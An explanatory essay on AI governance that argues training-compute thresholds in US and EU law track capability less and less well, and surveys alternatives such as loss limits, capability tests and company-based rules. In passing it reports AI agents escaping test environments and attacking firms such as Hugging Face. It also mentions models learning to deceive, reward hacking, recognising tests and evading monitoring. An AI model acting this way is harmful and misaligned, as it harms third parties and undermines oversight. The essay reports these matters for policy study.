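Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the text translated the June proposal and did not include everything the company wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted and criticised his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), arguing that a company should not open negotiations with its compromise. The revisions Cimino described in his reply concerned state powers, such as setting standards for independent evaluators, and not the compute threshold.

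The FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan (D-MA) and Jay Obernolte (R-CA), also uses financial thresholds. It would turn the approach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law and add an emergency power to shut models down. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). He reported that one early critic still opposed the bill because a regulator could move the thresholds later. Researchers had recommended a power to update thresholds so that they would not become obsolete, but that power gives people who distrust the regulator a reason to reject the law.

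### California's November report

In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger laws, and they reported on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main proposals, including state safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. If legislators take "all AI companies" literally, some duties would no longer depend on compute.

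SB 53 may not have required the companies to report the attacks that prompted Newsom's order, including the one on the AI model host Hugging Face. CalMatters explained in September that the law covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An attack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage could fall outside that definition even if the model was trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP. Lowering the compute threshold would not fix this, and the agencies proposed widening the definition of a reportable incident. They also wanted developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

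The agencies also proposed requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and allowing the state to limit it. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes this as a cap on how much compute a company can devote to having AI systems do AI research. Unlike the measures in the table above, which cover only what goes into training one model, this cap would apply to research that developers do by running models they have already trained. The proposals are not yet law. Legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to follow through.

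## 2024 to 2026: evidence that training compute tracks capability less well

Defenders and critics of training-compute thresholds often conflate the claim that more compute makes a given developer's models better with the claim that a fixed number of FLOP identifies the most capable models. A company may get a better model each time it uses more compute, while a rival with better methods trains a stronger one with a tenth as much. Laws with thresholds at $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP depend on the threshold identifying the right models, whereas Cotra's forecast and the chip controls depend mostly on more compute making models better. Most of the evidence since 2024 counts against fixed thresholds, and much less against the idea that more compute improves models.

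### Hooker's critique

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published a case against compute thresholds. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 language model with 180 billion parameters. Within a year, much smaller models were outperforming it, including a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

The gap between the two models is smaller in FLOP than in parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the Llama about $7 \times 10^{23}$, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute, though it has about a twentieth of the parameters. A fivefold difference in compute is still large for models released seven months apart.

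Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a finished model while adding little to its training FLOP count. They can fine-tune it on good examples, let it use tools such as a search engine, or prompt it to work through a problem in steps. If governments insisted on thresholds, she wanted them to update the thresholds as the field changed, for instance by covering a top percentile of each year's models, and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

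Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only selects models for closer inspection, which concedes much of this criticism. Defenders can also say that Falcon and Llama came from different developers at different times. Within the Llama 3 family, Meta's larger models beat its smaller ones, as the scaling laws predict. Hooker's evidence therefore shows that a compute threshold chosen in one year will sort models badly in the next, but it doesn't show that Meta gained nothing from its larger training runs.

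### Measuring the fall in required compute

How quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date depends on how fast algorithms become more efficient. Ho's team estimated this in 2024 from language models' published results on standard text-prediction tests. They fitted a scaling law in which each FLOP counted for more every year, and found the yearly gain that best explained why later models did better than earlier ones of the same size trained with the same compute. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but the results were noisy, so the interval around that estimate is wide. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement over the whole period than better algorithms did.

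Those tests measure how well a model predicts text, so the estimate leaves out anything developers do after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which Ho also worked, used scores on many tests of ability instead. Its estimates of the efficiency gain were higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The newest evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal records. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many tests on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster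 growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

This is a finding about the change of pace. Anthropic's training compute may have gone on growing, and contributing, as it had before. METR also did not express the gain in FLOP, but a rough conversion shows what it might mean for a legal threshold. Suppose that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, that Anthropic's training compute grows at the industry's rate of $g = 5$ a year, and that efficiency used to improve by $a = 2.7$ a year. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with no change in $g$, the yearly efficiency gain would have to become

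$$a' = \frac{(g \times a)^{1.9}}{g} = \frac{13.5^{1.9}}{5} \approx 28$$

The ends of METR's interval give about 10 and about 290. The central figure of 28 is a rough estimate, because some of the rise in the index probably comes from training methods that a single multiplier on compute describes badly, and any of the three assumptions could be wrong. But at a 28-fold annual rate, a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP would loosen about as much in one year as it would in three years at the threefold annual rate that many authors assume.

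Outsiders cannot check much of METR's work. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

### Efficiency helps the leaders too

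Defenders of compute governance expect governments that watch the largest developers to see new abilities before cheaper versions spread. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown set out the reasoning in 2023. Better efficiency has an access effect, which lets more people afford a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, which lets everyone, including the leaders, get a better model from the compute they already have.

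A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute can train today's leading model after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 2.7} \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

if efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year and nobody buys more chips. Add Cotra's assumption that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and the wait for a developer with a fixed budget is about 3.6 years. The leader will have used the same improvements in the meantime, and still has a hundred times the effective compute.

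At the 28-fold rate worked out above, the warning would last about 17 months. Training on the leader's outputs can shorten it, and secrecy can lengthen it, since the calculation assumes that everyone learns the new methods at once.

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that having more compute than others is valuable, and the access effect they describe explains why a fixed compute threshold fails.

### Reinforcement learning

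Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that emerging laws largely assumed that AI would become more capable through more pretraining. He cited growing evidence that this approach might be reaching its limits and that the big companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

Developers build such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts uses much of the compute.

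Reinforcement learning at first improved models with little added compute because developers had been using so little of it. For a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP of pretraining and $10^{24}$ of reinforcement learning, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%, which a regulator would hardly notice. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total. xAI said that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, which suggests that some developers have already passed the stage where more reinforcement learning adds little to the total. Reinforcement learning therefore undermines rules that count only pretraining, the kind Heim and Koessler recommended, more than rules that count all training compute.

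The best-known case of a drop in training compute is from OpenAI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was clearly better than GPT-4.5, released that February, but researchers at Epoch AI concluded that it had probably taken less compute to train. Their explanation was that extra post-training now improved models more per FLOP than extra pretraining. Getting the most from post-training on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too long with competitors close behind, so OpenAI used a smaller model.

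A fixed compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered only the weaker one. This does not show that compute had stopped helping OpenAI, because its methods changed between the two releases. A GPT-5 trained the same way with more compute might have been better still, and Epoch AI expected the next generation to need more compute again. OpenAI has not published the totals, so the finding rests on outside estimates.

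Progress on tests sped up when these methods arrived. Epoch AI dates the change in its index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. Its researchers also fitted separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models on several measures, and the reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. They could not say which ingredient was responsible, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute within the same few months. Another measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

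### Inference compute

In 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined the implications for governance of models that can give better answers by computing for longer. The same model may be harmless when one person uses it and dangerous when used by someone who can pay for a thousand times as much computation.

Capability that depends on inference takes more chips to reproduce, which is reassuring in one respect. Cotra's short-horizon figures implied that the chips used for one training run could run about 32 million copies of the model at human speed. If each copy needed a thousand times more computation to do good work, the same chips could run only about 32,000. Anyone who stole or downloaded the weights would also need many chips to get the full benefit.

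Ord worried more about inference inside the company. A developer can let a model think at great length, then train the next model on its best answers so that the new model produces similar answers quickly. The public might see little of this, and outsiders would then judge the company by its released models while its researchers worked with better ones.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* uses the cost of running models on METR's tasks to argue that recent gains probably don't come just from developers paying more for each answer, which cannot go on for long. An easy test, which a reader suggested, is whether spending on inference doubles faster than the length of task a model can complete. If it does not, rising costs alone cannot explain the gains.

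### Distillation

Distillation is the cheapest of these methods and the hardest to detect from a FLOP count. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) supposed in *What I learned this week* that a trillion tokens of a frontier model's output would be enough to copy most of its ability, which would cost $25 million at $25 per million tokens. He had no idea whether a trillion was the right number, and he warned that these rough notes contained many mistakes.

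Training on that much text would add little to the student's total compute. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek's V3 does, the usual formula gives $6 \times 3.7 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12}$, or about $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly 7% of V3's pretraining compute.

Patel doubted that companies could prevent this by hiding a model's reasoning, since a customer can ask the model to include its reasoning in the answer. He said companies that build coding products on someone else's model have another method. They can see which version of the code the customer finally accepted and reward their own model for reaching it directly.

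Distillation produces capable models with training compute far below any legal threshold, but it works only as long as another developer trains the stronger model. It spreads capability faster than the efficiency figures imply, but it doesn't show that a developer can lead the field with little compute.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The fixed threshold came into more serious doubt on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year had each taken less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, made the statement, which appeared the same day in a post by Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier, and that Kaplan thought outsiders had long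 overestimated what the largest models cost to train.

Until then, public estimates of the largest runs, including those from Epoch AI and David Sacks, had been five to ten times as high. Anthropic's figure also helps explain why it chose $10^{25}$ FLOP in the draft federal bill, since a threshold of $10^{26}$ would have missed most of its own releases. Under California's SB 53, the model-specific duties that begin above $10^{26}$ FLOP would not apply to a Claude model below that threshold, however capable it was.

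Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, and nobody outside the company has audited its statement. The statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest could still be above the line. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs on LessWrong, thought it was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP (discussion under *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The statement also covers only released models, and METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased ones between July and October.

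Anthropic's figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish reported by the LessWrong user backslashN. It may still differ from a total counted under the European rules, which also include some synthetic data generation.

Nesov's own estimates show how far off careful outsiders can be. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, working partly from the price of the models and the profit Anthropic probably made on running them. He later halved his estimate of the hardware, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and cut his estimate of the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. Part of his error may have come from the number format. He had assumed training on 8-bit numbers, where a chip performs at least twice as many operations a second as on 16-bit ones. Two runs on the same chips for the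 same time can therefore have quite different FLOP totals, and a legal threshold in FLOP could cover one and not the other.

The figure looked to backslashN like very bad news for international agreements that rely on finding large clusters. Nesov was less alarmed. If the first Fable 5 model needed $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and 2026 methods save about two-thirds of that, a copy would still take $10^{26}$ FLOP, and a cluster that could do this in a few months is hard to hide. But both of his inputs are guesses, and the saving will grow.

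### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

If FLOP no longer measure progress well, companies and governments need another metric. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published losses, which developers normally keep secret, for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. He also asked the industry to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

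Perplexity is another way of stating loss. For a text of $n$ tokens, where the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that really came next, the log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

and $e^{-L}$ is the model's typical probability for the right token (a geometric average). OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those models typically gave the right token probabilities of 37% and 40%. At 0.76, or 47%, OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, around 50%, but did not know what they would be.

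He wanted companies to agree on a first loss they would not go below until they had met a specific safety milestone. His example of such a milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. He worried that as soon as 2027, AI systems might find improvements to pretraining too quickly for monitoring research to keep up.

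A better algorithm lowers the loss a developer gets from the same compute, so a limit on loss, unlike a limit on FLOP, accounts for efficiency gains without anyone having to forecast them. But nobody can work out a model's loss from a cloud company's billing records, because measuring it requires the model itself and text that was not in its training data.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each uses its own test data and its own way of splitting text into tokens. If a new method splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before will have an 11% higher loss per token. A loss of 0.91 would become 1.01, an increase larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz passes on the concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for such a change between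 GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

He also noticed that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. The wall Caputo described was real enough for OpenAI when he wrote, but the company got past it starting with GPT-5.3, when the loss fell steeply.

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but used OpenAI's figures to argue that a limit on loss would restrain the wrong models. The table lists each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the capability index, as reported by Faisal and the Chinese technology site IT之家.

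| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Good pretraining tends to ensure a minimum level of ability, and reinforcement learning can add a great deal to it.

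The same table contains evidence that scale helps. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, but GPT-4.5 was much larger and scored ten points higher. OpenAI said it used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher on the index. So more compute continued to increase capability at OpenAI, in a stage of training that pretraining loss does not measure. However, the table has no FLOP totals, so it cannot show how well total training compute would have ranked these four models.

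Kaplan had two further objections. Companies under a limit on loss would find ways to keep the measured loss above it without making the model less capable. They might also pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. He said Anthropic's automated tests had found less misaligned behaviour in its larger recent models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but that the lower scores are hard to interpret because these models are also better at recognising a test.

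He preferred to measure the finished model's abilities, test whether it can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up AI research, and have independent auditors working inside the companies check the results. He also accepted part of Pachocki's case, that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than headlines suggested. Pachocki had already listed the failure to capture reasoning as a weakness of his measure, and he never proposed using loss alone. Kaplan's figures are decisive against a limit based only on pretraining loss, but weaker against one that also uses a score for the finished model. Both men could probably accept that combined limit.

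### Compute as a limit on research

The training run for one model uses a small part of a company's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went into the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. Anthropic's figure of less than $10^{26}$ FLOP does not show how much it spent on learning to train a model with so little compute.

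Many of those discoveries need large experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the efficiency gain comes from methods whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, and a lab with few chips would struggle to find them. Pachocki attributed most of the steep fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

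The leading companies have also been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply has grown. According to Epoch AI, they do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so they can grow by taking a larger share. Within a few years that share may be too large to grow much further, and their compute would then increase only as fast as chip factories and data centres can expand, which could slow progress in capabilities. Global spending on this infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

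METR, by contrast, saw no sign that a lack of compute for training or experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view.

AI systems that do research make chips more important in another way. A company's research used to be limited by either its compute for experiments or the people it had to think of them. When software agents do much of the work, the number of researchers a company can put on a problem depends on the compute it owns, because the agents run on chips. Training compute for a single model doesn't measure this capacity, so a company could stay below $10^{26}$ FLOP on every model it released and still have far more research capacity than any rival.

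## 2024 to 2026: the argument that compute forecasting left blind spots

Well before Anthropic disclosed its training totals, critics had used evidence of this kind to fault the researchers who study compute. They argued that these researchers learned to forecast AI by counting training compute and then tried to regulate it by the same count. In the critics' view, this prepared governments for very large training runs but left them badly prepared for any danger that a FLOP total doesn't show.

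Some of the facts fit this argument. Heim went from estimating the growth of training compute to recommending thresholds. In 2025 he and Sevilla, who had compiled the data on compute trends with him, wrote *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* with Erben and Negele for the European Commission's research centre. Officials also had reasons to like the forecasters' main assumption, that scale drives capability. Caputo points out that while this held, frontier AI was fairly transparent, predictable and centralised. Officials who relied on the assumption did not need to know much about what happened inside a company. When it became less reliable, they could list large training runs but had few ways to judge whether a model was safe.

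In June 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised the AI safety community for having backed FLOP thresholds instead of technical standards for deciding whether to release a model. Yonadav Shavit, who designed the 2023 scheme for inspecting chips, defended the thresholds as protection for small models. A release standard sets the tests a model must pass, and without some kind of threshold those tests would apply to a graduate student's model as well as to OpenAI's. This is a good answer to the claim that thresholds were useless, but Achiam could accept it and still say that the safety community neglected release standards.

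### Thresholds that never move

Cotra's 2020 report assumed that the compute needed for transformative AI would fall every year, though more slowly than it has in practice. The laws set fixed thresholds that left out this decline, so the report is hard to blame for them.

Lawmakers knew about the problem. An early draft of SB 1047 had allowed for it, and the EU AI Act lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to change its threshold, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. Legislators still started from fixed numbers, and the blind spot came mostly from their need for a quantity that companies could calculate. CSET described compute as "relatively straightforward to define, measure, and verify".

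Training compute has since become harder to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a compute threshold forces lawmakers to answer. They must decide whether calculations count twice when a run crashes and repeats them from an earlier copy, and whether running a model counts as training if it keeps learning after release. They must also decide whether the law covers a new model trained below the threshold if it uses a better design discovered by the same developer's model above the threshold. States may answer differently, so a model could be covered in one and exempt in another.

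Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how compute is counted create loopholes, and propose seven principles for closing them. Common accounting rules would settle whether crashed runs count. They would help little when a model designs its successor, because the discovery that makes the successor more capable adds nothing to its FLOP count. They also would not stop total compute from becoming a worse predictor of capability as reasoning training makes up more of it. According to Epoch AI, the compute spent on training models to reason had grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

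Ball had made a related point in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that a threshold rewards large developers for using less compute. Start-ups, universities and, because of American export controls, Chinese companies already had good reason to do so, and many of them publish their methods. If he is right, the chip controls have been helping to make the thresholds obsolete by encouraging efficiency.

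### Deployment and use

Cotra did neglect deployment in her forecast, barely discussing what the many copies of a finished model would do. Most duties in the threshold laws likewise fall on the company that trains a model.

While California legislators debated FLOP thresholds, legislators in Texas and at least a dozen other states considered similar bills on how businesses use AI. The Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan, insurance or schooling. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its scope would have been absurdly broad. For example, a small firm that posted a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

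Such bills mainly addressed discrimination and would have missed the dangers that worry people about frontier models. A model might learn to deceive during training, and its users would be unlikely to notice, let alone fix it. Other dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a powerful agent whose developer has kept it away from dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model at the same company that has been exposed to some. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. Developers also run many small models in parallel on one task. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A hundred such models working together would still have been below it, because the bill would have measured each model's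 training separately.

The gap exists because Cotra left deployment out and because the lawmakers who did consider how AI is used had a different kind of harm in mind.

### Models that do AI research

Cotra's 2020 model also left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. She corrected this in her August 2022 update, fourteen months before the White House chose its $10^{26}$ threshold. The policy was still based on the earlier view that the important event was the training of one big model, and this is the clearest gap between the forecasts and the law.

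A company can use a new model for months before releasing it, and outsiders may discover a problem before the company does. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Knowing how many FLOPs were used to train the models would not have warned anyone of the intrusion.

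In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in which Fist, Khan and colleagues found that companies disclose most information about automated AI research voluntarily and in a limited way, or not at all. Khan had earlier mapped the chip supply chain for CSET, and the move from chips to company practices reflects how the subject has changed. Two bills would fill part of this disclosure gap. The FRONTIER Act would make developers explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the risks of that use, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require reports on internal models, including any model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI development.

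### Small biological models

Critics most often cite biological design tools as an example. The drafters of the 2023 executive order had seen this problem and set a separate, much lower threshold for these tools, but AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it. That threshold ended when the order was revoked, and the California and New York laws have no separate threshold for such models.

Cotra's forecast was about general models that could transform the economy, so protein models were outside its scope. Officials copied this focus in "frontier" policy. But a better forecast would not have helped much, because no compute threshold separates dangerous biological models from harmless ones. Officials could lower the threshold until it covered every biological model, but they would then be regulating a great deal of ordinary biology.

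Other ways of deciding what to regulate have the same problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal, which covers only the largest companies, might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, and that they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and probably need close cooperation between governments. They prefer massive spending to make critical infrastructure resilient, partly by using frontier models for defence.

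### Standards, and people who can apply them

Achiam's complaint is about the evaluations that Heim and Koessler had expected to follow once a model crossed a compute threshold. Governments enacted the thresholds much faster than the evaluations. California's agencies proposed state safety standards only in November 2026, more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53.

By then, there was broad agreement that government lacked expertise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that seldom asks for new regulators, wrote in 2026 that existing government institutions were poorly equipped to evaluate cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks from frontier models. It suggested learning from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Lawfare reported that the executive branch was considering such a body for AI. All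 frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and they could appeal to the supervising agency and then to the courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture it. It would also need a way to decide who counts as a frontier developer, and Shavit wanted to use thresholds for that purpose.

The order of events is consistent with Achiam's view that attention to compute caused the shortage, but it doesn't prove that thresholds came "instead" of standards. A threshold can be written in one sentence of a statute, while a release standard requires tests that work, and in 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan still described the dangerous properties of models as murky and contested. Standards would probably have come late even if nobody had proposed a FLOP threshold. Still, the safety community endorsed the easier half of the plan, and it is fair to ask whether people who expected to rely mainly on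 evaluations should have pressed harder for someone to build them.

### Concentration of power

Cotra's forecast does not depend on who trains the first transformative model. Policy writers did care, because the small number of chipmakers and frontier developers made compute governable. The blind spot about the dangers of this concentration therefore arose when forecasts were applied to policy, and it is built into compute governance. Compute governance works better the fewer companies have large amounts of compute, so its supporters have some reason to welcome a concentration that is dangerous in itself.

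AI could concentrate power without anyone breaking a rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets. Sastry and colleagues had warned in 2024 that compute rules themselves could entrench companies and governments, but their safeguards were mostly limits on what regulators could do. More recent proposals also try to influence who gets to use the compute. Fist and colleagues required that none of their recommendations create an apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies. Westover and Sheffield (2026) write in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that one reason to let companies keep serving customers while restricting their research is that outside access spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

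### The reply from compute-governance researchers

The compute-governance literature discusses many of these limits. Sastry and colleagues discussed small models, cheap fine-tuning and abuse of power. Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues wrote in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) that more capable models were likely to have unexpected dangerous capabilities.

Heim had gone further in his 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thought controls could only delay wide access to dangerous models for a limited number of years, until algorithms became efficient enough. Wiblin thought a home computer might be enough in a decade or two. After that, both expected that governments and large companies would have to rely on having better AI than criminals and terrorists, with the defending systems acting too fast for people to take part. Both found this more terrifying than reassuring.

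This refutes the claim that the researchers could not see past training compute. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they prepared badly, because listing limitations in a paper doesn't train evaluators or pass a reporting rule for internal models. Heim described compute thresholds as a temporary tool, but legislators wrote them without an expiry date. The documents support the critics most strongly on fixed thresholds and on AI research inside companies, where better forecasts existed but legislators didn't use them. The documents support the critics least on biological models, where the critics have no better tool.

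### Rules for companies instead of models

As a remedy, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws cover particular companies rather than particular models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties concerning all its risky activities, including how it guards its algorithms, vets its staff and uses models internally.

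The idea of regulating frontier AI developers, rather than individual models, is borrowed from finance. A drug regulator can approve one product at a time because a pill doesn't usually become riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so American law regulates the bank. Frontier developers seem more like banks because they change their models constantly.

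Regulating companies instead of models removes some tedious legal problems. Under a rule about models, a developer might have to publish a report for each new model, and a court might have to decide whether a fine-tuned version of an old model is new. Under a rule about companies, the developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running, so nobody would need to decide which models count as new. A legislature could also combine the approaches by using a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run as the trigger for regulating the whole company. SB 53 partly does this by adding duties for developers with large revenues.

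A company might avoid the spending test by splitting itself up so that no part spends $1 billion. Courts already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, and it would be hard to hide among so few frontier developers. The more serious weakness, which the forecasts share, is the assumption that the most dangerous work is expensive. That assumption is safer for a company's whole research budget than for a single training run, because the budget includes the experiments that make a cheap run possible. But the test would still miss a capable model from a company that spends $200 million.

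### Measuring the capability itself

Another remedy is to test what a model can do instead of using compute as a proxy. President Trump adopted a version of this on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention training compute.

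The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose which partners get early access. The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licences or pre-release approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless considered the system it set up significant, and called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

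A capability trigger doesn't depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress. If developers learn to reach the same hacking ability with a tenth of the compute, their model still qualifies, and so would a small model like o1-mini if it scored high enough on the benchmark. But unlike with a FLOP threshold, a developer can't know before training whether its model will qualify, and since the benchmark is secret, it may not know afterwards without asking. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out a worse problem, which is that a law triggered by dangerous abilities gives companies a reason not to look for them, at a time when the public depends on those companies to find them. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not trigger it.

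Shavit's argument also applies here. A benchmark doesn't automatically exempt small developers, because any model might score highly and someone has to test it to find out. This matters little while the scheme is voluntary. If Congress made it compulsory, legislators would probably want an inexpensive first filter to decide who must be tested, and compute or spending would be the obvious candidates. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to develop a capability-based definition that can change over time.

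### Limiting the compute used for research

Neither remedy limits how fast a company can improve its models by having AI do the research. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Within weeks the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of options based on how companies divide their compute. In one, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so a company that did ordinary research under a safety label would pay for it alone but share the benefits with its rivals.

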